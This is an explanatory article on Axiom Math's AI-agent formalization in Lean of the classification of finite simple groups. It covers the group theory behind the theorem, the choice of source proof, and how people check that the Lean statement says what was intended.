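# Axiom's Lean formalization of the classification of finite simple groups

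## The announcement and the theorem it concerns

On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The theorem gives a full list of the finite simple groups, the indivisible parts that make up every finite system of symmetries. About a hundred mathematicians had proved it on paper over several decades, in roughly 15,000 pages, but no computer had checked the whole proof. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as Lean), and the project produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 2.05 million declarations (named definitions and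 theorems) in it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

Axiom Math, legally Axiom Quant Inc., is a California startup that builds AI systems for mathematics. Its founder, Carina Hong, was a Stanford doctoral student with no product when The Information reported that she was trying to raise $50 million. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) reports that the company raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Its main tool, AxiomProver, takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and develops a proof. Five journals had accepted AxiomProver's proofs, in articles with human authors, when Axios published *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

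### Groups and their simple parts

A cube can be rotated in 24 ways that leave it looking the same, since any of its six faces can end up on top, in any of four orientations. These rotations form a group. Doing one after another gives one of the 24, and every rotation has an inverse that undoes it. In general, a group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The operation must be associative (bracketing makes no difference), there must be an identity element that changes nothing, and every element must have an inverse. The products ab and ba need not be equal, and for rotations of a cube they usually differ. A group is called abelian if ab and ba are always equal.

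Of the 24 rotations, one is the identity. Six are quarter turns and three are half turns about an axis through the centres of opposite faces. Eight are third-turns about a long diagonal, which joins opposite corners. The other six are half turns about an axis through the midpoints of opposite edges. Each rotation permutes the cube's four long diagonals in a different way, and four objects have exactly 4! = 24 permutations. The rotations therefore form the same group as S₄, the group of all permutations of four objects, apart from the names of the elements. Groups that match in this way are called isomorphic, and a classification of groups counts them as one.

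A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. The four turns of the cube about the vertical axis (by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) form a subgroup. By Lagrange's theorem, the size of a subgroup always divides the size of the group, and here 4 divides 24. A subgroup H is normal if ghg⁻¹ lies in H for every h in H and every g in the whole group. For the cube, ghg⁻¹ is the same turn as h, made about the axis to which g moves h's axis. The turns about the vertical axis are therefore not a normal subgroup, because a rotation that tips the cube over makes the vertical axis horizontal. The identity and the three half turns about the face axes do form a normal subgroup, because rotating the cube only rearranges those axes, and a half turn remains a half turn. This subgroup is the Klein four-group, V₄.

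One can divide a group G by any normal subgroup N. If we treat elements of G that differ only by an element of N as the same, the resulting classes form a group, the quotient G/N, with |G|/|N| elements. Dividing the cube's group by V₄ means ignoring the half turns about the face axes. Rotations then differ only in how they permute the three axes, which gives 24/4 = 6 possibilities. If N is neither G itself nor the trivial subgroup (the identity alone), this breaks G into two smaller groups, N and G/N. A simple group has more than one element and no such normal subgroup.

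One can repeat the division until only simple pieces remain. For the cube's group a full chain of subgroups is

{1} ⊂ C₂ ⊂ V₄ ⊂ A₄ ⊂ S₄, with 1, 2, 4, 12 and 24 elements.

Here C₂ contains the identity and one half turn from V₄, and A₄ consists of V₄ and the eight third-turns. Each subgroup is normal in the next one up, and the successive quotients have 2, 2, 3 and 2 elements. All four quotients are simple, since a group of prime size has no subgroups except itself and the trivial group. The choice of C₂ was arbitrary, as V₄ contains three half turns. By the Jordan–Hölder theorem, for any finite group, all chains that cannot be refined further give the same simple quotients, each the same number of times, though perhaps in a different order.

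Movshovitz-Hadar, in an introduction for teachers, compares this with the factorization of whole numbers into primes and adds that groups are a bit more complicated. The same simple groups can fit together in several ways. For example, the rotations of a cube and the turns of a wheel by multiples of 15 degrees both form groups of 24 elements with simple quotients of sizes 2, 2, 2 and 3, but only the wheel's group is abelian. The classification lists only the simple groups, and nobody expects a comparable list of all finite groups.

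The cube's group is also unusual in that its simple pieces are all small and abelian. For S₅, the group of permutations of five objects, the chain is {1} ⊂ A₅ ⊂ S₅, with quotients of 60 and 2 elements. It has no further steps because A₅ has no normal subgroups other than itself and the trivial group. A finite group is called solvable if its simple pieces all have prime size. S₄ is solvable and S₅ is not, which is why there is a general formula in radicals for equations of degree four but not for equations of degree five.

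### The list of finite simple groups

The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group is cyclic with a prime number of elements, alternating on at least five symbols, of Lie type, or one of 26 sporadic groups.

A cyclic group consists of the repetitions of a single element, such as the turn that moves each of a wheel's p evenly spaced spokes to the next. When p is prime, the group is simple by the divisibility argument above. These groups are the only abelian ones on the list, because every subgroup of an abelian group is normal.

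The alternating group Aₙ consists of the permutations of n symbols that an even number of swaps can produce. It has n!/2 elements. The family starts at five symbols because A₄ contains the normal subgroup V₄, which also splits the cube's group.

Groups of Lie type, named after the Norwegian mathematician Sophus Lie, are mostly groups of matrices over finite fields. A finite field is a finite number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and one exists for each prime power q and for no other size. The easiest family to write down is PSLₙ(q). Take the n × n matrices of determinant 1 with entries in the field of q elements, and treat two of them as the same if one is a multiple of the other by a number. For n = 2 this gives a group of order

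q(q² − 1) / gcd(2, q − 1).

*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn 2026) proves in Lean that PSLₙ(q) is simple for all n ≥ 2, except for PSL₂(2) and PSL₂(3), which has 12 elements and is isomorphic to A₄. Several families have such exceptions at their smallest parameters. There are sixteen families: four classical, labelled A to D (PSLₙ(q) is type A), five exceptional (E₆, E₇, E₈, F₄ and G₂), and seven twisted, which are constructed using an additional symmetry of a group of one of the other types.

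Simple groups of small order are sparse. There are 168 cyclic simple groups of order below 1,000, one for each prime, and five non-abelian ones, all of the form PSL₂(q).

| Order | Group | Other descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | A₅ | PSL₂(4), PSL₂(5) |
| 168 | PSL₂(7) | PSL₃(2) |
| 360 | A₆ | PSL₂(9) |
| 504 | PSL₂(8) | |
| 660 | PSL₂(11) | |

The families overlap among their smallest groups, as the right-hand column shows. These overlaps do not affect the classification, which requires only that each simple group appear at least once.

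A sporadic group is one of the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. The French mathematician Émile Mathieu discovered five of them in the 1860s and 1870s. The smallest, M₁₁, consists of all the products one can form from two particular 11 × 11 matrices, and it has 11 · 10 · 9 · 8 = 7,920 elements. Zvonimir Janko found the sixth, a group of order 175,560, nearly a century later, in 1965. Mathematicians found or predicted the other twenty within about ten years. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted it independently in 1973, and Griess constructed it in 1980. A proof that the list was complete was worth so much effort because the five Mathieu groups had wrongly looked like the only exceptions for most of a century.

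Authors count the same list of groups in different ways. Some count 18 infinite families by adding the cyclic and the alternating groups to the 16 families of Lie type. Others count 27 sporadic groups by including the Tits group, named after Jacques Tits. It comes from the twisted family ²F₄(q), where q is an odd power of 2. At q = 2 the group in this family is not simple, but it contains a simple subgroup half its size, the Tits group, which has 17,971,200 elements. G₂(2) is not simple either and also has a simple subgroup half its size, but that subgroup already occurs in another family of Lie type, whereas the Tits group occurs nowhere else. Strictly speaking, the Tits group is not a group of Lie type, so it can be counted as the 27th sporadic group or placed with the family it comes from. Höhn places it with the family, which gives the usual count of 26 sporadic groups.

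The order of a finite simple group almost identifies it. By the classification, the only different simple groups with the same order are A₈ and PSL₃(4), both of order 20,160, and pairs from the families B and C at rank three or more over fields of odd size. The rank is the subscript in names such as G₂ or E₈, and it grows with the size of the matrices. Even these pairs are easy to tell apart by their involutions, the non-identity elements that undo themselves when repeated. The rotation group of the cube has nine involutions in two classes, half turns about face axes and half turns about edge axes, because no rotation of the cube turns one kind of axis into the other. A₈ also has two classes of involutions, while PSL₃(4) has only one.

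Proving the classification requires constructing the groups on the list and showing that no others exist. Most of the difficulty lies in the second step. Höhn's atlas, which appeared a month before Axiom's announcement, covers only the construction. It had reached eight families and fifteen sporadic groups, with the Monster among the eleven still missing. Axiom's theorem needs both steps because, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), in the Lean version every finite simple group is isomorphic to some group that the code has already constructed.

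### What Lean checks

Formalizing mathematics means rewriting its definitions, statements and proofs in a language in which a computer can check every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) reserves the term "formal proof" for a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing and then led its formalization. Several languages exist for this purpose. The one most mathematicians now use is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013.

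Every object in Lean has a type. The number 3, for instance, has the type of natural numbers. A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that an object has the right type. A small part of Lean, the kernel, does this check and determines whether a proof is accepted. The rest of the system, including the commands that people and AI models use to write proofs quickly, only prepares objects for the kernel to check. Mistakes in writing a proof therefore normally waste time but do no other harm.

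Very few proofs start from nothing, and new Lean proofs can use anything in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib in 2017 from parts of Lean's core library, and human experts review what is added. According to Hales, it has nearly 300,000 theorems, more than 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines, from over 700 contributors. Axiom's code is about seventeen times as long as Mathlib.

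A very small theorem about groups, complete with its proof, looks like this in Lean:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem inverse_undoes {G : Type*} [Group G] (a b : G) :
    a⁻¹ * (a * b) = b := inv_mul_cancel_left a b
```

The first line loads Mathlib. The next part, up to `:=`, states that for any elements a and b of any group G, the inverse of a times the product of a and b equals b. The proof follows, and here it is only the name of a Mathlib theorem applied to a and b.

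The length of a statement has little to do with the length of its proof. The next one is just as short:

```lean
theorem odd_order {G : Type*} [Group G] [Finite G]
    (h : Odd (Nat.card G)) : IsSolvable G
```

In words, if a finite group G has an odd number of elements (the hypothesis h), then G is solvable. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved this in 1963, in a paper of 255 pages. Apart from a few changed names, the Lean statement is the main theorem of *odd-order*, a Lean project whose proof was completed on 15 July 2026. A simple group is its own only piece, so a solvable simple group has prime order. Every non-abelian finite simple group therefore has even order, as the five in the table do.

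Lean will compile a false statement, though never a proof of it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He writes in two lines that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean's kernel guarantees only that a proof fits its statement. To find out whether the statement is the theorem they had in mind, people must read it and every definition it uses. That takes a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is a project in itself for the classification, whose statement involves the definitions of 26 sporadic groups and sixteen families of matrix groups.

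Until recently, people wrote formal proofs by hand, which was slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. In autoformalization, an AI system reads the paper and writes the formal proof. Hales dates the method's practical arrival to 2026 and lists the steps that led there. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. autoformalized the prime number theorem, although people still had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. The following January, Josef Urban reported producing 130,000 lines of formalized topology in two weeks. In March Math Inc. completed a formalization of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, and in September Anthropic announced a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days. Axiom's formalization of the classification is more than three times as long as the Fermat formalization.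 Nine days after releasing it, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, some 16 million lines covering a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

Line counts are a loose measure of mathematical content, however. Pruning later cut the sphere-packing proof from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. The text that the AI has to read is a better guide to a project's difficulty. Math Inc. followed the proof by Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators, and Urban used a standard textbook by James Munkres. The original proof of the classification has no comparable text, because it is spread over more than 500 articles.

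## Choosing which proof to translate

Axiom had two written proofs to choose from. The first-generation proof, the original, was completed in 2004. The second-generation proof reworks it in a single series of books, which Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began in 1982. The Lean code follows the first-generation proof, according to Cureton and colleagues.

Both proofs work with a minimal counterexample. Suppose the list of simple groups is incomplete, and let G be a missing group of the smallest order. Every simple group smaller than G is then on the list, so the composition factors of G's proper subgroups are all known. Both proofs therefore use facts about the known simple groups at almost every stage to show that G is on the list after all.

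### From an involution to a group

G is not abelian, because the abelian simple groups are on the list. It has even order by the Feit–Thompson theorem, so it contains an involution t. The centralizer of t, C_G(t), is the subgroup of elements g with gt = tg. It is a proper subgroup, since otherwise t and the identity would form a normal subgroup of G.

In 1954, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam, Richard Brauer proposed identifying a simple group from the centralizer of an involution. Solomon's *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (1995) calls this the first close approximation to the strategy that eventually worked. Brauer and Kenneth Fowler gave it a foundation by proving that only finitely many simple groups can have an involution with a given centralizer (Remmert and Waldecker, *Big mathematics*).

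One can prove this by counting products of involutions. Let n be the order of C_G(t) and m the number of involutions in G. The conjugates gtg⁻¹ of t are all involutions, and there are |G|/n of them, so m ≥ |G|/n. Now take two different involutions u and v with product x = uv. Then uxu⁻¹ = vu = x⁻¹, so u inverts x. If any elements of G invert x, there are exactly as many of them as there are elements commuting with x. At most |C_G(x)| pairs therefore have the product x. There are m(m − 1) pairs in all and |G| − 1 possible products, so some x other than the identity satisfies

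|C_G(x)| ≥ m(m − 1) / (|G| − 1), and hence |G| / |C_G(x)| ≤ 2n².

The left-hand side of the last inequality is the number of cosets of C_G(x), the equal-sized blocks C_G(x)g into which the subgroup divides G. Multiplication by elements of G permutes these blocks, and because G is simple, different elements give different permutations. This gives the Brauer–Fowler bound in the form

|G| ≤ (2n²)!

The bound is far too large for an exhaustive search. If the centralizer has four elements, the bound is 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ elements, but the only simple group whose involution centralizers are all Klein four-groups is A₅, which has 60 elements.

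A₅ does have this property. It is the rotation group of the icosahedron, and its involutions are half turns. The only rotations in the group that commute with a half turn are the identity, the half turn itself and the half turns about two perpendicular axes.

The converse uses Sylow subgroups. If 2ᵃ is the highest power of 2 that divides |G|, a Sylow 2-subgroup of G is a subgroup with 2ᵃ elements. G always has one, and any two are conjugate. Each contains an involution that commutes with all its elements, so it lies inside an involution centralizer. Here it must be a Klein four-group V. Let N be the normalizer of V, which consists of all g with gVg⁻¹ = V. N must be larger than V, because otherwise a theorem of Burnside would give G a normal subgroup of index four. The elements of N outside V permute the three involutions of V in a cycle, because an element that fixed one of them would lie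 in its centralizer, which is V. So N has 12 elements, and all involutions of G are conjugate, which means that G has |G|/4 involutions.

N has |G|/12 cosets, so a coset contains three involutions on average, and N contains exactly three. No other coset can contain more than three. If u and hu are involutions in the same coset, with h in N, then u inverts h, so h lies in both N and uNu⁻¹. These two subgroups have no involution in common, so they share at most three elements, which leaves at most three choices for h. Every coset therefore contains exactly three involutions, and the involutions in each coset other than N invert a subgroup of order three in N. N has only four such subgroups, and a similar argument shows that different cosets give different subgroups. Hence N has at most five cosets. G permutes them and has order at most 60, and the only simple group that fits is A₅.

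Between 1950 and 1965 Brauer and others developed methods for many problems of this kind. Sometimes the answer was a new group, as when Janko found his first sporadic group by asking which simple groups have an involution whose centralizer is the product of A₅ and a group of two elements. The programme also required determining which groups could occur as centralizers, which Solomon counts among the main challenges remaining in 1965. Nobody knew this in general, so there was no list of problems to work through.

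### Groups of small 2-rank

The general methods need several commuting involutions. The 2-rank of a group is the largest r for which it has a subgroup of 2ʳ elements consisting of commuting involutions and the identity. No non-abelian simple group has 2-rank one, but some, such as A₅, have 2-rank two, and these needed separate proofs.

The A₅ argument is the smallest case of a theorem that Gorenstein and John Walter proved in 1964. Testa's lecture slides, *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2026), give the theorem in two forms. In the first, a simple group whose Sylow 2-subgroups are dihedral (the symmetry groups of regular polygons, with V₄ as the smallest case) is either PSL₂(q) for an odd q greater than 3, or A₇. The second covers any finite group G with such Sylow subgroups, but it describes only the quotient G/O(G), where O(G), the core, is the largest normal subgroup with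 an odd number of elements. Later stages need the second form because they apply it to subgroups of the minimal counterexample, and these subgroups are usually not simple. Jonathan Alperin, Brauer, Gorenstein and Lyons dealt with the other possible Sylow subgroups of 2-rank two. The complete result for 2-rank two adds the 3 × 3 groups PSL₃(q) and their twisted relatives PSU₃(q) for odd q, the Mathieu group M₁₁, and PSU₃(4).

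From here on, G has 2-rank at least three. The first-generation proof treats some other small groups separately, using finer measures of size than the 2-rank.

### Two types of group

In matrix groups, involution centralizers can differ greatly between fields of odd and even size. Over a field of odd size, a typical involution is a diagonal matrix with m entries −1 and r entries 1. The matrices that commute with it consist of an m × m block and an r × r block. Each block contributes a smaller, nearly simple matrix group of the same family. Over a field of even size, −1 equals 1, so this involution does not exist. An involution there looks like the identity matrix with one extra 1 off the diagonal. For 3 × 3 matrices of determinant 1, its centralizer is a solvable group of matrices that are upper triangular in a suitable basis.

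A group is quasisimple if its only abelian quotient is the trivial one and dividing it by its centre leaves a non-abelian simple group. The blocks of determinant 1 in the odd case are quasisimple, apart from a few very small ones. A component of a group H is a quasisimple subgroup that can be reached from H through a chain of subgroups, each normal in the one before. G has component type if the centralizer of some involution, after division by its core, has a component.

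The other possibility is that G has characteristic 2 type. A 2-local subgroup of G is the normalizer of a non-trivial subgroup whose order is a power of 2, and involution centralizers are examples. G has characteristic 2 type if every 2-local subgroup H has a normal subgroup Q, whose order is also a power of 2, that contains every element of H commuting with all of Q. No involution centralizer in such a group has a component.

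Apart from small cases, where the distinction can be unclear, a simple group has one type or the other. For example, PSL₂(7) is a matrix group over a field of odd size, but it is isomorphic to PSL₃(2), which is over a field of even size, and its involution centralizers are dihedral groups of order 8.

Proving the division into types requires controlling the cores of the centralizers. In principle, the core of C_G(t) could be an arbitrarily complicated solvable group, but in the known simple groups it is small. For example, each involution centralizer in PSL₂(11) has order 12, and its core has order 3. Signalizer functors, which Gorenstein introduced building on Thompson's ideas, transfer information from the whole group G to these cores.

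Let A be a subgroup of 2-rank at least three made up of the identity and commuting involutions. A signalizer functor θ assigns to each involution a in A a subgroup θ(a) of C_G(a) that has odd order and that conjugation by elements of A preserves. The choices must agree with one another, in the sense that

θ(a) ∩ C_G(b) ⊆ θ(b) for all involutions a and b in A.

By the Signalizer Functor Theorem, the groups θ(a) generate a subgroup Θ that still has odd order. If Θ is non-trivial, it is not normal in G, because G is simple, so its normalizer M is a proper subgroup. Further work then shows that M is strongly embedded, which means that M has even order but M ∩ gMg⁻¹ has odd order for every g outside M. (The subgroup N in the A₅ argument is strongly embedded in A₅.) Helmut Bender determined all the simple groups with a strongly embedded subgroup, and none of them has one that is the normalizer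 of a non-trivial subgroup of odd order. So Θ and every θ(a) are trivial.

The obvious choice for θ(a), the core of C_G(a), would make all these cores trivial, but it does not always meet the compatibility condition. The exceptions lead to the Unbalanced Group Theorem and the B-conjecture. The outcome is that a component found after dividing the centralizer by its core comes from a component of the centralizer itself. Solomon calls this work the longest chapter of the classification.

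### Standard components

If G has component type, then except in one configuration, Michael Aschbacher's component theorem provides an involution whose centralizer consists mostly of a single component K. K is normal in the centralizer, and the subgroup of elements commuting with K has an odd-order intersection with each of its other conjugates. Such a K is called a standard component. Its simple quotient is smaller than G, so it is on the list.

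This gives Brauer's programme the list of problems it had lacked. For each known quasisimple group K, one must find all simple groups G in which K is a standard component. If K is the alternating group Aₙ₋₄, for example, one answer is Aₙ, where the involution (1 2)(3 4) commutes with all even permutations of the remaining n − 4 symbols. The Lyons sporadic group is an answer when K is the double cover of A₁₁, a quasisimple group twice the size of A₁₁. Solomon estimates that this strategy, extended to elements of odd prime order, covers roughly half of the classification.

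### Characteristic 2 type and the quasithin case

When G has characteristic 2 type, the involution centralizers contain no components, but centralizers of elements of odd prime order may. Solomon's 2018 progress report, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, gives an example with 6 × 6 matrices over a field whose size is a power of 4. An element of order three can have three eigenspaces of dimension two, and its centralizer then consists of three 2 × 2 blocks, each with a component.

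The room for this depends on a number e(G) that Thompson introduced. It is the largest r such that, for some odd prime p, some 2-local subgroup contains a product of r cyclic groups of order p. For most groups of Lie type over fields of even size greater than two, e(G) is the rank.

If e(G) is at least three, theorems of Gorenstein and Lyons and of Aschbacher leave three possibilities. Some element of odd prime order may have a standard component in its centralizer, in which case Robert Gilman and Robert Griess identify G much as before. G may instead have a subgroup that plays the role of a strongly embedded subgroup for an odd prime, but Aschbacher ruled this out. Otherwise, the centralizer of some involution has a large normal 2-subgroup whose centre has two elements. Sixteen of the 26 sporadic groups satisfy this condition, including the Monster, where the subgroup has 2²⁵ elements. Solomon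 recalls that Franz Timmesfeld's 1976 breakthrough on such groups persuaded group theorists that the discovery of new sporadic groups would end.

Groups of characteristic 2 type with e(G) at most two are called quasithin. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith classified them in two volumes published in 2004, after an earlier treatment proved incomplete. *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики* (Самойлова, 2026) gives the length of the two volumes as 1,221 pages. The argument begins with a Sylow 2-subgroup T. If T lies in only one maximal 2-local subgroup, that subgroup is strongly embedded and Bender's theorem applies. Otherwise, there are two 2-local subgroups that contain T and together generate G. The overlaps between their cosets define a geometry on which G acts. With a short list of exceptions, this is the geometry of a group of Lie type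 of rank two over a field of even size.

### Identifying the group

Each branch ends with a group G that has certain subgroups in common with a group on the list. It remains to prove that the two are isomorphic. Generators and relations often make this possible. Suppose G contains elements s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, each its own inverse, such that

(sᵢsᵢ₊₁)³ = 1 for neighbours, and sᵢsⱼ = sⱼsᵢ for all other pairs.

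Swaps of neighbours in a row of n symbols satisfy the same relations, and these relations determine the symmetric group Sₙ. The elements of G that satisfy them therefore generate Sₙ or one of its quotients. Robert Steinberg, Charles Curtis and Jacques Tits found similar relations for groups of Lie type.

Each sporadic group needs its own proof that a group with the predicted properties exists and that there is only one. Some of these proofs used computers. For example, a computer helped find the two explicit matrices used to construct Janko's first group. Testa warns that many of the calculations in the classification have not been thoroughly verified. A formalization must redo or replace these calculations, whichever written proof it follows.

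### The second-generation proof

Gorenstein and Lyons wanted a single series of books containing a complete proof that relied only on a short, explicit list of background results. The existing articles were hard to use, and some cited other articles that never appeared in print. Solomon joined the project in 1982. The background list included the Feit–Thompson theorem, for which later authors had published a revised proof, and the existence, uniqueness and basic properties of the sporadic groups. For the quasithin case, the series relies on the volumes by Aschbacher and Smith.

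The new proof instead divides simple groups into odd and even type, and each type into small and large. The same argument covers large groups of both types. It is based on finding components in centralizers of elements of prime order p, with p = 2 whenever possible. Even type is broader than the older notion of characteristic 2 type, under which a single 2-local subgroup not of characteristic 2, however small, put a group among the odd cases.

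The first six volumes of *The classification of the finite simple groups* by Gorenstein, Lyons and colleagues (1994) came out between 1994 and 2005, and the seventh in 2018. At that point Solomon expected twelve volumes and hoped to finish by 2023. The eighth was to complete the proof for groups of odd type, leaving three pieces of the even case. One covered groups that resemble both a group of Lie type over a field of even size and one over a field whose size is a power of 3. Another concerned analogues of strongly embedded subgroups for odd primes, for which Gernot Stroth had written a 600-page manuscript. The last was groups with e(G) = 3, and Solomon thought the finish date depended mostly on it. The series had reached ten volumes by 2023, with Inna Capdeboscq as a co-author of the ninth and tenth. In *The state of finite simple groups* (2024), a discussion among Lean users, Wu described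 the final volumes in November 2024 as near completion.

### The case for each source

The second-generation proof is clearly better for a human reader. Unlike the older literature, it uses one notation, states its assumptions and collects the argument in one place. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that a Tsinghua University team formalizing parts of the classification from the original sources could not tell in advance how much it would have to read, and that it found conflicting definitions and some errors in those sources. By August 2026 the team had formalized four theorems, including the Feit–Thompson and Bender theorems, from 1,037 pages in 15 books and papers.

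The first-generation proof, however, was complete. A formal proof cannot have gaps, so a project based on the ten published volumes of the second-generation proof would have had to find the missing parts elsewhere. Parts of the first-generation proof would not fit there without changes. For example, Aschbacher's two papers on e(G) = 3 assume characteristic 2 type, while the second-generation proof needs the result for groups of even type.

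The old proof is also easy to divide among many workers. Testa pointed out in March 2026 that much of it consists of separate arguments for particular cases, which might allow automated formalization to run in parallel. In the 2024 discussion, Kevin Buzzard suggested the classification as a standard challenge for AI. He thought its arguments were more elementary than the machinery behind Fermat's Last Theorem, but that the proof was too long for people to formalize. These points also apply partly to the second-generation proof, but that proof's greatest benefit, a uniform presentation, matters less in a formalization, which has to restate every definition in one language anyway.

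Axiom probably chose to work from a single proof partly to avoid extra dependencies, and only the first-generation proof was complete. Borrowing a theorem from another proof means also borrowing the definitions and earlier theorems it relies on. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), when the agents found a faulty step in an article by Walter, switching to the second-generation argument would have brought in a mass of new dependencies.

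Even within the first-generation proof, someone has to choose which articles to follow, because several may prove the same theorem. Cureton and colleagues report on the project's website that the initial blueprint, the plan Axiom's agents worked from, was based on 139 source works. They count 715 papers and books for the project as a whole.

### The longest proof?

In the first volume of their series, Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon estimated the original proof at 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages, and the usual figure of 15,000 is the upper end of that range. They added that the proof included duplications and false starts, so a reader who knew which parts were needed could skip some pages. The estimate also predates the 1,221 pages on quasithin groups by ten years. 韩 gives a total of nearly 20,000 pages for papers and books together.

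The second-generation proof gives an idea of how much of this is necessary. Solomon expected it to fill 6,000 to 7,000 pages when Thomas interviewed him for *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (2015), and Wu later put it at about 5,000. Part of the saving comes from smaller fonts, which Solomon joked were one of the project's big contributions. The total also leaves out the background results and the quasithin volumes.

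Axiom introduces the classification as the longest proof in the history of mathematics, but the body of its announcement limits the claim to proofs written by humans. That limit is necessary because computers have produced much longer ones. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that any division of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two classes puts three numbers with a² + b² = c² in the same class. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes. At 3,000 characters a page, the classification's 15,000 pages come to 45 megabytes, less than a millionth of that. Axiom's Lean code is also much smaller, at around four gigabytes if its lines average 100 characters. But the 200 terabytes record an enormous number of similar steps in a search through cases, which a short program can generate, while the classification needed new ideas throughout.

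The classification is closer in size to other formal proofs that follow human mathematics. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas in its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while the classification has 2.05 million declarations, including definitions. Axiom's two large projects are similar in length per page of source text. The classification takes about 2,900 lines of Lean per page if the original has 15,000 pages, and the Stacks Project takes about 2,100.

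## Stating the theorem in Lean

All of Axiom's code serves to prove one theorem, but Lean cannot check whether that theorem is the classification. People have to decide what the Lean text should express and then read it to make sure it does. A mathematician who knows Lean will quickly notice that Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem allows zero. In a longer statement, the same kind of mistake can be harder to notice because it is several definitions below the theorem.

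A theorem and its Lean version sometimes differ. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard writes on Xena that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not include the paper's main result. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra from 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results.

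AI can also mistranslate individual sentences. In *FormaTheoria*, which describes the Tsinghua project on parts of the classification, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list errors including a lost assumption, a mistranslated quantifier, a different object under the same name, and a conclusion that is too weak. Lean can accept all of these because it checks only that the text is well formed. In a small trial without review, their system correctly translated six of ten items from the literature.

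### A statement for the groups below order 1,000

The classification for groups with fewer than 1,000 elements is short enough to write out in full:

```lean
import Mathlib

abbrev PSL₂ (F : Type) [CommRing F] : Type :=
  Matrix.ProjectiveSpecialLinearGroup (Fin 2) F

def SmallSimpleGroups : Prop :=
  ∀ (G : Type) [Group G] [Finite G] [IsSimpleGroup G], Nat.card G < 1000 →
    (Nat.card G).Prime ∨
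    Nonempty (G ≃* alternatingGroup (Fin 5)) ∨
    Nonempty (G ≃* PSL₂ (ZMod 7)) ∨
    Nonempty (G ≃* alternatingGroup (Fin 6)) ∨
    Nonempty (G ≃* PSL₂ (GaloisField 2 3)) ∨
    Nonempty (G ≃* PSL₂ (ZMod 11))
```

The sign `∨` means "or", and `Nonempty (G ≃* H)` means that an isomorphism exists between G and H. `ZMod 7` is the field of integers modulo 7, and `GaloisField 2 3` is the field with 2³ = 8 elements. In words, a finite simple group with fewer than 1,000 elements either has a prime number of elements or is isomorphic to A₅, PSL₂(7), A₆, PSL₂(8) or PSL₂(11).

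The statement is false without the hypothesis `[Finite G]`, even with the bound of 1,000. `Nat.card` gives the number of elements of a finite group and, by convention, 0 for an infinite one. Infinite simple groups exist, and each would satisfy the bound because 0 is less than 1,000. As in the Fermat example, someone reading the text as ordinary mathematics could easily overlook the zero.

All the terms in this example come from Mathlib, so a reader can rely on definitions that human experts have reviewed. The full classification also needs the other families of Lie type and the sporadic groups, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic ones.

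### The statement in Tau Ceti

The theorem that Axiom's system proved is in Tau Ceti, an open Lean library written by AI. The statement is five lines long. According to Buzzard, its file imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files of Tau Ceti, but only about 5,600 of these lines contain definitions that affect the statement's meaning. The rest are mostly lemmas and proofs, which a reader can skip because the kernel checks them and they cannot change what a definition means.

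5,600 lines would fill about 110 pages at 50 lines a page. Stating other famous problems in Lean also takes a lot of groundwork. Buzzard mentions a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

A reader should start from the five lines and follow each definition, including the details Lean fills in automatically, until only Mathlib terms remain. When the code multiplies two elements, for example, Lean looks up which multiplication belongs to that type, and a wrong entry would define a different group. Tau Ceti also keeps changing, so the reader needs the exact version that Axiom's proof uses.

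People control Tau Ceti's roadmaps, which describe in ordinary language, with a little Lean, what the library should contain. AI systems write all the library code and review it using rubrics written by people, which include checks for wrong formalizations and statements that are only vacuously true. People can report problems, but they leave the repairs to AI. The Lean FRO, a nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating the project.

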